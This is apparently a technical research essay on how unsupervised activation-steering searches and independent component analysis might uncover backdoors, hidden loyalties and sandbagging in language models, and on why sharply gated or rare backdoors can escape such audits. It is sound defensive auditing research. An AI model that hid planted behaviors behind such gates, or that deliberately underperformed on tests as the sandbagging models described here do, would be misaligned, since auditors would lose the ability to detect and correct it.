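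Whether averaging misses a backdoor depends on how the backdoor works. A rare trigger doesn't by itself lower the gain, so averaging won't miss a direction that makes the model respond with abuse whatever the user has asked. It is more likely to miss a hidden loyalty, because the gain is probably zero on many topics.

Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction near the top of the ranking can account for an arbitrarily small share of the variance in ordinary activations. This supports Mack and Turner's view that a search for large effects can find directions along which ordinary activations hardly vary.

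How a search measures a direction's effect can also change the ranking. *An exploration of the J-lens* describes a search on Gemma-4-31B that first measured effects by the length of the change in the final activation. By this measure, a few directions dominated, but steering along them did very little. Before the model turns its final activation into token scores, it rescales the activation's numbers, some by about 30 times as much as others. A large change in a number that the model then shrinks has little influence on the output. Once the ranking accounted for the rescaling, these directions no longer stood out.

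MELBO and Power Steering normally use an earlier target layer, so the same distortion needn't occur. But they too give changes of equal length equal weight in every direction, so directions with large but inconsequential effects could use up part of the budget. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* instead trains its add-ons to change the model's output probabilities, using a modified KL divergence, and then extracts steering vectors from the average difference in activations. This ties the search more closely to what the model writes, though a behavior that alters only a few words may also have little effect on the probabilities.

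### Deep causal transcoders

MELBO measures how far the target-layer activations move, but it doesn't model the direction in which they move. Deep causal transcoders, a later development of MELBO, do both. Let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the change at the target layer caused by a push $\theta$, averaged over tokens and prompts. The method assumes that

$$\Delta(\theta)=\sum_\ell f_\ell(\langle v_\ell,\theta\rangle)\,u_\ell+\text{error}$$

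Each term represents a simple circuit. The inner product $\langle v_\ell,\theta\rangle$ is the amount of the push along an input direction $v_\ell$. The function $f_\ell$ turns this amount into a response along an output direction $u_\ell$ at the target layer. In a backdoored model, $v_\ell$ might represent the presence of the trigger and $u_\ell$ the planted behavior. The error term covers everything that such circuits cannot describe.

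The true functions $f_\ell$ are unknown, so the researcher replaces each one with a strength $\alpha_\ell$ times one standard function, then looks for the directions and strengths that best match the derivatives of $\Delta$ at zero. This method has three versions.

The linear version uses the function $x$, so it depends only on the first derivative, the Jacobian. If the directions are orthogonal, the input directions are the right singular vectors, the output directions are the left singular vectors, and the strengths are the singular values. Apart from the averaging, this is the same calculation as Power Steering and gives the same kind of ranking.

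The quadratic version uses $x^2$ and depends only on second derivatives, which describe how the response to a push changes as the push grows. Its strengths measure curvature, so a direction whose effect is proportional to the push has zero strength, however large that effect is.

The exponential version uses $e^x-1$, which combines all orders:

$$e^x-1=x+\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{x^3}{6}+\cdots$$

Here $R$ determines how much the higher orders count. If it is small, the Jacobian dominates. When $R$ is small enough for the derivatives at zero to describe $\Delta$ accurately, fitting this version is equivalent to maximizing

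$$\sum_\ell\langle u_\ell,\Delta(Rv_\ell)\rangle-\frac12\sum_{\ell\neq m}\alpha_\ell\alpha_m\langle u_\ell,u_m\rangle\big(e^{\langle v_\ell,v_m\rangle}-1\big)$$

where every $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$ has length 1. The first sum measures causal importance. For any input direction, the best $u_\ell$ points along the change that the push causes, and the importance then equals the length of that change. This is almost the same quantity that MELBO maximizes. The second sum is a penalty on pairs of terms that have similar inputs and similar outputs. If two inputs are orthogonal, the factor in brackets is zero, so the penalty does nothing to stop orthogonal directions from producing the same behavior.

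The algorithm for the exponential version, orthogonalized gradient iteration, leaves out the penalty and encourages variety in another way. It starts with approximate singular vectors of the Jacobian and then repeats four steps:

1. Make the input directions orthogonal.
2. Push the model by $R$ along each input direction, and take the resulting change as the new output direction.
3. Calculate which change to each input direction would most increase the response along its current output direction, and use that as the new input direction.
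4. Restore every direction to length 1.

The algorithm replaces the directions in each round instead of adjusting them slightly, so the final input directions don't have to be orthogonal. It updates all of them in parallel. On a 7-billion-parameter model with one prompt, it can find 512 directions in about 30 seconds on a single H100 processor.

The last step is to calculate the strengths, which provide a natural ranking of the directions. If the directions don't overlap, each strength is the causal importance divided by $e-1$, or about 1.72. Premise 1 therefore holds approximately for this method too, but "effect" now means the length of the average change for a push of size $R$. Suppose one direction moves a single token out of 100 by 10, and another moves all 100 tokens by 0.5, all the same way. The average changes are 0.1 and 0.5, so the transcoder ranks the second direction higher. MELBO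 with $p = 2$ would rank the first higher, because the sums of the squared changes are 100 and 25.

To choose $R$, the researcher draws random directions and uses the Jacobian to predict the effect of pushing along each one. The predictions become less accurate as $R$ grows, and the researcher picks the $R$ at which their total squared error reaches a fixed value. This is meant to make the nonlinear part of the response large enough to matter without overwhelming everything else. An error value of 0.5 worked for several models of around 7 billion parameters, with ten layers between source and target.

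However, random directions provide little information about any particular backdoor, because a random vector of length $R$ in 5,120 dimensions typically has a component of only $R/\sqrt{5120}$, or about 1.4% of $R$, along any given direction. The calibration can find a push size at which the model generally stops responding linearly, but that size may not be enough to activate a specific planted behavior.

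### Random noise

The simplest way to disturb a model is to add random noise, which optimizes nothing and ranks no directions. Premise 1 is false for such a search, but the effects still come mostly from strong directions. For a small random push of length $R$ in $d$ dimensions, the average squared change at the target layer is

$$\frac{R^2}{d}\left(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots+\sigma_d^2\right)$$

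A direction with a singular value of 3 contributes 100 times as much to this total as one with a singular value of 0.3. Noise is equally likely to push along any direction, but a push along a direction with a larger singular value is more likely to have a noticeable effect.

Noise can still be useful for breaking a mechanism rather than activating one. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used it to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. They added noise to the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, rather than to its activations. They gradually increased the noise from zero, measured the test score at each level, and repeated this with five random seeds. Their statistic was the best score with noise divided by the score without it.

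Adding noise to a model that isn't sandbagging should rarely make it much better at a test. In a sandbagging model, noise may disrupt whatever is holding the score down before it destroys the underlying ability. Tice and colleagues found this pattern in several models, including one whose score rose about tenfold. But the auditor needs a test that would reveal the hidden ability, and disrupting a model's hidden loyalty with noise might not raise its score on any test.

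### A backdoor behind a gate

The following example shows how the push size and the choice of algorithm can change what a search finds. Suppose that the source layer has only two dimensions and that a push $\theta=(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ changes the target layer by

$$\Delta(\theta)=3\theta_1u_1+10\max(0,\theta_2-2)\,u_2$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are orthogonal and have length 1. The first term could be a change of tone that grows steadily with the push. The second represents a gated backdoor, which does nothing until $\theta_2$ exceeds 2 and then grows quickly.

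At zero, the Jacobian has singular values of 3 and 0. The backdoor does not affect the Jacobian there, so more rounds of power iteration cannot find it. The linear transcoder misses it for the same reason. The quadratic transcoder finds neither direction, because every second derivative at zero is zero.

MELBO's results depend on $R$. A push entirely along the first axis has a gain of $3R$, while one entirely along the second has a gain of $10(R-2)$ once $R$ exceeds 2. The gains are equal when $R=20/7$, or about 2.86. The table also shows how often a random starting point leads to the backdoor if the search always climbs smoothly to the nearest maximum.

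| Push size $R$ | Gain along the first axis | Gain along the second axis | Random starts that find the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 16% |
| 20/7 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 22% |
| 4 | 12 | 20 | 31% |

At $R=4$, the backdoor direction has the largest gain, but most runs still miss it. The first axis and the backdoor direction are both local maxima, separated by a low point about 33 degrees from the first axis. A run that starts between the first axis and that low point climbs back to the first axis. Runs that start with a negative $\theta_2$ also move away from the backdoor.

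In the row for $R=2.5$, by contrast, the backdoor has a smaller gain than the change of tone, but 16% of starts find it because it is still a local maximum. Premise 1 is therefore wrong about MELBO. This matters to an auditor because the search can find a weaker direction first if it happens to start in the right place.

Deflation also helps in this example, because once MELBO has found the first axis, the only directions left at right angles to it are the two ends of the second axis. One opens the gate and the other does nothing. The exponential transcoder can also find the backdoor at $R=4$ if one of its starting directions points far enough along the positive second axis. It then gives the backdoor a strength of about 11.6, compared with 7.0 for the change of tone.

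These odds would be much worse in a real model. With 5,120 dimensions, a random vector of length 4 typically has a component of about 0.06 along the backdoor's direction, but the gate opens only above 2. The backdoor would have no effect at the starting point and no slope toward it, so the search would climb toward something else. Restarting a few hundred times would barely help, and deflation would still leave thousands of directions to try.

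A real gate is unlikely to be this abrupt, because most current language models use smooth functions in their MLPs. If we replace $\max(0,\theta_2-2)$ with the smooth function $\ln(1+e^{\theta_2-2})$, minus a constant so that no push still means no change, the backdoor's singular value at zero is

$$\frac{10}{1+e^{2}}\approx1.2$$

Power Steering would then find the backdoor but rank it below the change of tone. If the gate is five times as sharp, the singular value falls to about 0.0005, and the backdoor would be very hard to distinguish from thousands of unimportant directions. How easily these searches find a backdoor therefore depends partly on how sharply the model learned to separate triggered from ordinary inputs. MELBO elicited the abusive backdoor from a prompt without the trigger, so that model's gate must have had enough slope for the search to follow.

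## Which directions can be identified at all

In the gated backdoor example, we assumed that the model had one direction for the change of tone and another for the backdoor. Nobody knows this in advance about a real model. The same computation might divide equally well into two other directions, each a blend of tone and backdoor, and then even a search with unlimited time could return the blends. Researchers in source separation have studied this problem for decades and have worked out when the data are enough to determine the correct division.

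### What identifiability means

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a statistical model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. For any settings $a$ and $b$,

$$P_a = P_b \;\Rightarrow\; a = b$$

Their example of a model that isn't identifiable is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same coin as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. More tosses give a better estimate of the ratio but can't determine the two numbers separately. A better method of analysis wouldn't help either, because identifiability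 is a property of the model.

Something similar happens with two speakers in a room if their signals are Gaussian. Suppose that at each instant $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(s_1,s_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{2}\right)$$

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of many draws is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. A rotation of 45 degrees, for example, gives

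$$y_1=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad y_2=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}$$

and these are also independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The recordings therefore can't show whether the speakers produced $s_1$ and $s_2$ or $y_1$ and $y_2$, however long the microphones run. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, stresses that this exception is genuine and doesn't come from some weakness in the proofs.

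### Principal and independent components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. It uses only variances and covariances. Comon (1994) points out in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* that this information can enforce independence only up to second order, and that PCA's directions are therefore orthogonal.

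Real sources rarely mix at right angles. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, give an example with two independent sources, each uniformly distributed with variance 1, and two sensors that record

$$x_1=2s_1+3s_2,\qquad x_2=2s_1+s_2$$

A plot of the recordings fills a parallelogram whose edges run along $(2,2)$ and $(3,1)$, at about 45 and 18 degrees to the horizontal axis. These edges are the directions that the two sources contribute. PCA instead works from the covariance matrix

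$$\begin{pmatrix}13&7\\7&5\end{pmatrix}$$

and returns directions at about 30 and 120 degrees. The first is a blend of the two sources, and the second matches neither.

Independent component analysis (ICA) also uses the shape of the distribution. It usually begins by rescaling the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction. After this step, the covariances provide no further information, and only a rotation remains to be found. ICA then looks for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian, because a sum of independent variables is generally closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

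One measure of this is kurtosis. For a variable $y$ with mean 0 and variance 1, it is $\mathbb{E}[y^4]-3$, which equals 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. In the example, a direction at angle $\varphi$ to the first source (after rescaling) has kurtosis

$$-1.2\,(\cos^4\varphi+\sin^4\varphi)$$

The excess kurtosis is −1.2 when the direction lines up with either source and −0.6 halfway between them, so we can find the correct rotation from the data. With two Gaussian sources, it is 0 at every angle, so it can't be used to tell one rotation from another.

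Under Comon's theorem, the data determine the mixing directions if the sources are independent, at most one is Gaussian, there are as many sensors as sources, and the mixing is invertible. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) states that once each component is scaled to variance 1, any other solution with independent components differs only in the order and signs of the components. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to proofs by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

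The scale also cannot be determined from the data, since a loud speaker far from the microphones and a quiet one close to them can produce identical recordings. Hyvärinen and Oja note that any component can be called the first, because the recordings are sums and the terms of a sum can come in any order. The theory therefore doesn't imply that the loudest voice comes out first, and if a method finds loud voices first, that preference comes from its algorithm. Activation search differs slightly on scale, because the researcher sets the length of the push, which gives each direction a definite gain.

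These results also extend to cases with more sources than sensors. This matters because many researchers believe that language models use more directions than an activation has dimensions, which they call superposition. According to *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024), when no source is Gaussian, the data uniquely determine the mixing directions if and only if no two of them lie along the same line, so the directions do not have to be orthogonal.

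### Why the Jacobian is not enough

An activation search works with the model's response to pushes, but it meets the same difficulty. Suppose that for small pushes, the computation between the source and target layers consists of $r$ circuits of the kind that transcoders assume. If circuit $i$ has input direction $v_i$, output direction $u_i$ and strength $\alpha_i$, the Jacobian is

$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\alpha_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

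Knowing $J$ exactly doesn't determine the circuits. We can write $J=(JM^{-1})M$ for any invertible matrix $M$, so the rows of $M$ could serve equally well as the input directions.

Power Steering uses singular value decomposition, which requires the input directions to be orthogonal to one another, and the output directions too. This makes the answer unique, apart from signs, if the singular values are all different. If two are equal, rotating their input directions and output directions together leaves $J$ unchanged, as with the Gaussian sources. Even a unique answer recovers the model's own circuits only if those circuits are orthogonal.

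Suppose two circuits have equal strength and orthogonal outputs, but their input directions are $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, which are 53 degrees apart. The first singular vector lies halfway between these directions, and the second pushes one circuit up and the other down. This may not matter much to an auditor, because a push along the first singular vector activates each circuit at 89% of full strength, so a bad behavior could still appear, mixed with something else. But a behavior that requires nearly full strength to trigger might not appear.

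Closely spaced singular values also make the singular vectors sensitive to small errors. If two singular values are 1 and 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the off-diagonal entries of the matrix can rotate the singular vectors by 32 degrees. With singular values of 3 and 1, the same error rotates them by less than a third of a degree. The top few directions in a ranking may have well-separated singular values, but thousands of weak ones must fit in a narrow range, so the search could easily return mixtures of them.

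### What higher derivatives add

Higher derivatives can remove the ambiguity. The reason is easiest to see with polynomials. The expression $x^2+y^2$ looks the same in any rotated coordinates, so it contains no information about which axes someone used to write it. The expression $x^3+y^3$ does contain that information. If $p$ and $q$ are coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes

$$x^3+y^3=\frac{p^3+3pq^2}{\sqrt2}$$

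and the cross term $pq^2$ shows that $p$ and $q$ are the wrong axes.

The second derivatives of a model's response form a tensor, here a three-way array of numbers with one index for the output and two for the inputs. If the response is a sum of circuits, this array is a sum of simple terms, one for each circuit:

$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{r}a_i\otimes b_i\otimes c_i$$

Each entry of a term is the product of three numbers, one from each of the term's vectors. Kruskal proved in 1977 that a decomposition into such terms is often unique. *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) traces the theorem to a statistical model of hidden classes.

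The condition depends on how independent the vectors are. Let $k_a$ be the largest number such that every set of $k_a$ vectors among the $a_i$ is linearly independent, meaning that no vector in the set is a combination of the others. Define $k_b$ and $k_c$ in the same way. The decomposition is unique, up to the order of the terms and the scaling of the vectors, if

$$2r+2\le k_a+k_b+k_c$$

The condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, though *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) reports examples that miss it by one and have more than one decomposition. *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (2025) gives a simpler corollary that the decomposition is unique if the $a_i$, the $b_i$ and the $c_i$ are each linearly independent sets. The input directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ are linearly independent, as the corollary requires, although singular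 value decomposition blends them.

Kruskal's condition can hold when there are more circuits than dimensions. If activations have 5,120 dimensions and every set of 5,120 vectors is linearly independent, the condition holds for up to 7,679 circuits, while singular value decomposition can return at most 5,120.

However, the outputs have to differ as well. If two circuits move the target layer along the same line, then $k_a$ is 1, and the condition fails whatever their input directions are. The failure is real in this case, because the contribution of two such circuits to the second derivatives is a single output direction times

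$$v_1v_1^{\top}+v_2v_2^{\top}$$

which doesn't change if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are replaced by $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(v_1-v_2)/\sqrt2$. Third derivatives can separate the two inputs, for the same reason that $x^3+y^3$ reveals its axes. This is an argument for the exponential transcoder, which draws on derivatives of every order. But uniqueness doesn't provide a practical way to compute the answer. Finding the best decomposition of a tensor is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case, and nobody has proved that the exponential version's algorithm recovers the true directions.

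### When the mixing is nonlinear

ICA is no longer guaranteed to recover the sources if they can mix in any smooth, invertible way. Suppose each point in the round Gaussian cloud is rotated around the center by an angle that grows with its distance from the center. Each ring of the cloud turns onto itself, so the cloud looks the same as before. The new coordinates are just as independent as the old ones, even though they are complicated blends of them. The same problem arises with non-Gaussian sources, because stretching each axis suitably can turn any continuous distribution into a Gaussian, and reversing the stretch after the rotation restores the original shape.

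Hyvärinen and colleagues credit Darmois with the first construction of this kind, in 1952. Given any two variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, he defined a third,

$$z=P(X_2<x_2\mid X_1=x_1)$$

which is the rank of $x_2$ among the values that occur with that $x_1$. This $z$ is independent of $x_1$, and together they contain all the information in the original pair. Almost any function of the data could take the place of $x_1$, so almost anything could pass for an independent component. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized the result slightly in 1999.

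Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any set of two or more independent factors with a density can be transformed in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one, yet the distribution stays the same. A method that sees only the data therefore can't tell which set produced it. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to separate factors such as shape and position. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They conclude that separating factors without labels may still be possible in practice, but that it requires assumptions about both the models and the data.

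Several kinds of extra information can restore identifiability:

- **Restrictions on the mixing.** *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) mentions limiting the permitted nonlinear functions as one option. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) discusses assumptions about which sources influence which measurements, and concedes that they can be too restrictive in practice.
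- **Time.** If each source depends on its own past, the sources must be independent across time lags as well as at each moment. This rules out many false solutions, including the swirl.
- **A second observed variable.** If the distributions of the sources change with something the researcher can observe, such as the segment of a recording, each value of that variable adds constraints. The method may need many distinct values.

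*Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, uses a language model's own behavior as extra information. It sorts the model's replies into classes, such as refusing and complying, and assumes that each hidden concept can by itself switch some inputs from one class to another. With a further assumption about how the concepts determine the class, the paper proves that the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale. In a synthetic test with two factors and a nonlinear mixture, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.92 with the true ones, compared with 0.67 for a method that only learned to reconstruct the data. But the method needs inputs from every class, and an auditor who has never triggered a backdoor has no inputs that produce the backdoor behavior.

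### What activation search can do that microphones cannot

An auditor who records activations only on ordinary prompts can't identify the direction for a backdoor that never fires, just as source separation can't recover the voice of a speaker who stays silent throughout a recording. Activation search avoids this problem because the researcher chooses which perturbations to apply and can try directions that ordinary activations don't use. It also doesn't require the hidden components to be statistically independent or non-Gaussian.

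The impossibility results for nonlinear mixtures don't apply directly, because they concern an unknown function of unseen sources. Here the researcher has the function and chooses its inputs. How to divide this known function into components is still uncertain and depends on what counts as a component. In deep causal transcoders, a component is a shallow circuit gated by one direction. If such circuits describe the response up to a small error and differ enough from one another, the derivatives can determine their directions. The error must be small relative to the circuit in question, though. An error of 0.01 hardly affects a circuit of strength 3 but could hide one of strength 0.0005.

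Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, raise the more basic objection that behavior alone can't identify a steering vector. If $Jv_0=0$, where $J$ is now the Jacobian from one layer to the model's output scores, then small pushes along a steering vector $v$ and along $v+v_0$ have the same effect. They tested this on two models and five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, by adding a random vector of length 1 at right angles to the steering vector. This made little difference to how strongly the replies showed each trait.

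This matters less for activation search than it might seem. Among all the vectors with a given linear effect, the shortest one contains no ineffective part like $v_0$. A search that fixes the push size and maximizes the effect should favor that vector, since any length along $v_0$ adds nothing to the effect. The experiment is also weak evidence for directions with exactly zero effect, because a short random push usually changes little. A direction that has no effect on one prompt may also affect another, so an ambiguity that exists for each prompt separately could disappear across many prompts.

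### Many directions for one behavior

A better reason to doubt the picture of separate circuits is that very different vectors can produce the same behavior. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes an experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. It began with a MELBO vector that made the model answer in Python code, even when the request was unrelated to programming. A modified search then looked for more vectors that produced the same average change at layer 16 as the original, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. It returned 1,558 vectors before their lengths began falling to zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, and some of the later ones produced JavaScript rather than Python.

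Several gates with the same output explain these results better than a linear response or a single gate does. The orthogonal vectors each had the same effect, but the average of the first 20 made the model refuse the request, as it normally would. If each of the 20 opens a different gate, their average pushes each gate only a twentieth as far, which may not be enough to open it. A linear response can't explain the refusal, because the average of 20 vectors with the same linear effect would have that effect too. A single gate can't easily explain it either. Orthogonal vectors can all open the same gate if they are long enough to each have a sufficient component along its direction, but then their average would also have a sufficient component.

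The result of this experiment could therefore still be consistent with one-direction gates, but the gates would be harder to identify because second derivatives can't separate circuits that share an output.

It isn't clear that all these vectors reflect something the model uses in normal operation. The original vector had a length of 7, and the later code vectors were much longer. Some of them stopped producing code when the researcher shortened them to 7, and many would not have shown up as duplicates if the search had been fixed at that length. The vectors may be artificial inputs that happen to have the right effect, like the carefully chosen noise that makes an image classifier mistake one object for another. The post considers this explanation and the possibility that the model represents common concepts redundantly, but doesn't settle on either.

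Another result suggests that duplicates do take up many of the directions a search returns at a fixed push size. An exponential transcoder trained on eight harmful requests returned 512 directions for a 7-billion-parameter model, and almost half of them (240) made the model less likely to refuse such requests. These 240 were variations on one behavior, though the prompts probably made refusal unusually prominent.

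Supervised vectors show something similar. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. The vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a maximum cosine similarity of 0.086, but they mostly changed the same behavior, how readily the model acted on its own initiative. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the directions that a sparse autoencoder assigned to the same concepts. The matching direction appeared among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. Either the steering vectors or the autoencoder's directions could be wrong, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each concept has a single direction that any good method will find.

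An auditor needs only one vector that exposes a backdoor, so a backdoor with hundreds of such vectors would be easier to find. But common behaviors may have far more vectors. In the Qwen experiment, the vectors for writing code and for bypassing refusals had many close equivalents, while a vector that made the model answer as an alien species had few. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison covers only four behaviors and the explanation came after the result. If the pattern holds generally, it supports the worry about limited budgets, since few vectors would produce a rare planted behavior and many more would produce common ones.

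### Many behaviors for one direction

A single direction can also produce several behaviors. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector that produces four behaviors, such as writing with negative sentiment, at four different vector lengths. At each length, the vector produces only one of the four. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward one task, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task.

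The first experiment is difficult to explain under the assumption of one-direction gates. A gate moves the target layer along a single line, so a longer vector should produce more of the same change. To produce four separate behaviors, the vector would have to open several gates in turn, and before each new behavior appeared, the previous gate would have to close or other gates would have to cancel its effect. With the exponential transcoder's standard function, gates never close again as the vector grows, so it would have to rely on cancellation. A large enough collection of gates can imitate almost any response, so the result doesn't strictly refute the assumption, but it weakens the case for expecting a few gates to approximate the response with a small error. Alternatively, the response at the target layer might be simple, and the later layers might turn different amounts of the same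 change into different behaviors. In that case, the search could identify the direction perfectly without identifying any one behavior.

One objection is that Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, and an activation search might never find one like them. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good account of what makes some steering vectors more natural than others, and that trained vectors often steer better than averages of activations. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats linearity as a law, but the experiments show only that such directions exist, not how common they are. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear. MELBO's vectors could be mostly well behaved, but finding out requires testing them at several lengths. An auditor who tests each vector at only one length could miss a harmful behavior that it produces at another.

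### Identifiable in principle, out of reach in practice

Even when every condition holds, a direction is identifiable only in the sense that ideal measurements would determine it. A search may still fail to find a weak component within its budget. For example, the direction of the backdoor with a sharp but smooth gate has a singular value of about 0.0005, and exact arithmetic would easily separate it from the change of tone. But a search that keeps only the top dozen directions would probably never reach it, and if it did, rounding errors might blend it with other weak directions.

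A backdoor behind the abrupt gate is harder to find, because derivatives of any order at zero miss it. Measuring the response to every possible push would still identify it. With a push size of 4, the gate opens for any push within 60 degrees of the backdoor's direction. Those pushes cover a third of all possible directions in two dimensions, but fewer than one in $10^{300}$ in 5,120 dimensions.

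## Which components come out first

Even when ideal measurements would determine every component, they don't determine the order in which a search returns them. Premise 2 of the argument assumes that a search with a limited budget returns the strongest components first. In source separation, the order depends on what the method maximizes, where it starts, and how it avoids finding the same component twice.

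### The same two features in three orders

PCA always takes the direction with the most remaining variance, so its components come out in a fixed order. Power Steering does the same calculation with $J^\top J$ in place of the covariance matrix, so its order is also fixed.

ICA does not find components in a fixed order. In FastICA, the algorithm that Hyvärinen and Oja recommend, the researcher starts with a random vector $w$ and repeatedly adjusts it to make the projection $w\cdot x$ less Gaussian. With $n$ components, non-Gaussianity has $2n$ local maxima, one for each component and sign, and the search can stop at any of them. To find the next component, the researcher starts again and, after every step, subtracts the parts of the new vector that lie along the earlier ones. MELBO works in much the same way.

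The search maximizes a quantity called a contrast function. Miettinen, Taskinen and colleagues (2014), in *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis*, show that if this function is absolute kurtosis and every run finds the highest maximum available, the components come out in order from largest to smallest absolute kurtosis. But a real run may stop at a lower maximum, and then the order depends heavily on the starting vector.

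The order also affects how accurate the results are. Nordhausen, Ilmonen and colleagues (2011), in *Deflation-based FastICA reloaded*, propose a procedure that extracts the components in the best order for accuracy. It first estimates all the components with another method and then uses those estimates to choose the order (*Independent Component Analysis for Compositional Data*, 2020), so it doesn't help someone who can estimate only the first few.

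A small example shows how much the choice of contrast function matters. Suppose that someone records activations in which every direction contains Gaussian noise with variance 1, and that two directions also carry a feature. The common feature adds 2 to half of the samples and subtracts 2 from the rest. The rare feature adds 10 to 0.1% of the samples and does nothing to the others. The rare feature is obvious to anyone who looks along its direction, but it raises the variance there only from 1 to about 1.1:

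$$1+10^2\times0.001\times0.999\approx1.1$$

Its excess kurtosis is large, because kurtosis depends on fourth powers and a few samples lie very far from the average:

$$\frac{10^4\times0.001\times0.999\times(1-6\times0.001\times0.999)}{1.1^2}\approx8.2$$

Hyvärinen and Oja also suggest contrast functions that grow more slowly than a fourth power. One compares the average of $e^{-y^2/2}$, where $y$ is the projection scaled to variance 1, with the $1/\sqrt2$ that a Gaussian variable would give. The table shows how each measure scores the two features.

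| Measure | Common feature | Rare feature | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 5 | 1.1 | Common |
| Absolute excess kurtosis | 1.28 | 8.2 | Rare |
| Difference in the average of $e^{-y^2/2}$ | 0.053 | 0.016 | Common |

In the last two rows, two versions of ICA extract components from the same data in opposite orders. Hyvärinen and Oja prefer the slower-growing functions because kurtosis can depend on only a few extreme observations, which may be errors. That is good advice for cleaning up a recording, but an auditor may be looking for those few observations.

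A kurtosis search can also miss some features. A feature that is either present or absent has a fourth cumulant proportional to $1-6p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of samples that contain it. This is zero when $p$ is about 21%, so the search would miss a feature that appears in about a fifth of the samples, however large the feature is.

Preprocessing can also reverse the order. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) considers a collection of documents with one topic each, where topic $i$ accounts for a share $w_i$ of the collection. The method builds a tensor of third moments from the words, in which each topic contributes a term with weight $w_i$. Whitening the data first, which rescales it so that the second moments are equal in every direction, changes the weight to $1/\sqrt{w_i}$. If one topic covers 99% of the documents and another covers 1%, their weights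 are 0.99 and 0.01 before whitening and about 1.005 and 10 after it, so the rare topic becomes the stronger one.

### How many samples a rare feature needs

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows the variances and kurtoses exactly. In practice, the researcher estimates them from a limited number of samples, so chance alone makes some directions look more variable than others.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked out when a real difference in variance stands out from this noise. Suppose there are $N$ dimensions and $M$ samples, with at least as many samples as dimensions, and that the true variance is 1 in every direction. The direction that varies most in the samples will then appear to have a variance of about

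$$\left(1+\sqrt{N/M}\right)^2$$

With 4,096 dimensions and ten samples per dimension, this is 1.73. Now suppose that one direction has a larger true variance, $\ell$. The largest variance in the samples separates from the rest only if

$$\ell>1+\sqrt{N/M}$$

Below this threshold, the largest sample variance converges to the value that noise alone would produce, so PCA's top direction does not indicate whether the feature exists.

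For the rare feature, $\ell$ is about 1.1, so the number of samples has to exceed

$$\frac{N}{(\ell-1)^2}=\frac{4096}{0.1^2}\approx410{,}000$$

About 410 of these samples would contain the feature. If the feature were ten times rarer, appearing in 0.01% of samples, $\ell$ would be 1.01, and PCA would need about 41 million samples.

These figures assume that every direction without the feature has the same variance, which strongly favors PCA. A language model's activations also vary with topic, tone, language and much else, and any direction with a true variance above 1.1 would rank ahead of the rare feature no matter how many samples the researcher collected. Baik and colleagues proved their result for complex Gaussian data and only conjectured the same threshold for real-valued data. A feature that is usually absent isn't Gaussian, so the sample counts are only estimates.

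A kurtosis search has a sampling problem of its own. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical noise sample has a length of $\sqrt{4096}=64$. If the search vector points straight at one such sample, the projection contains a single value of 64 among ordinary values of around 1. With 410,000 samples, this one outlier produces an excess kurtosis of about

$$\frac{64^4}{410{,}000}\approx41$$

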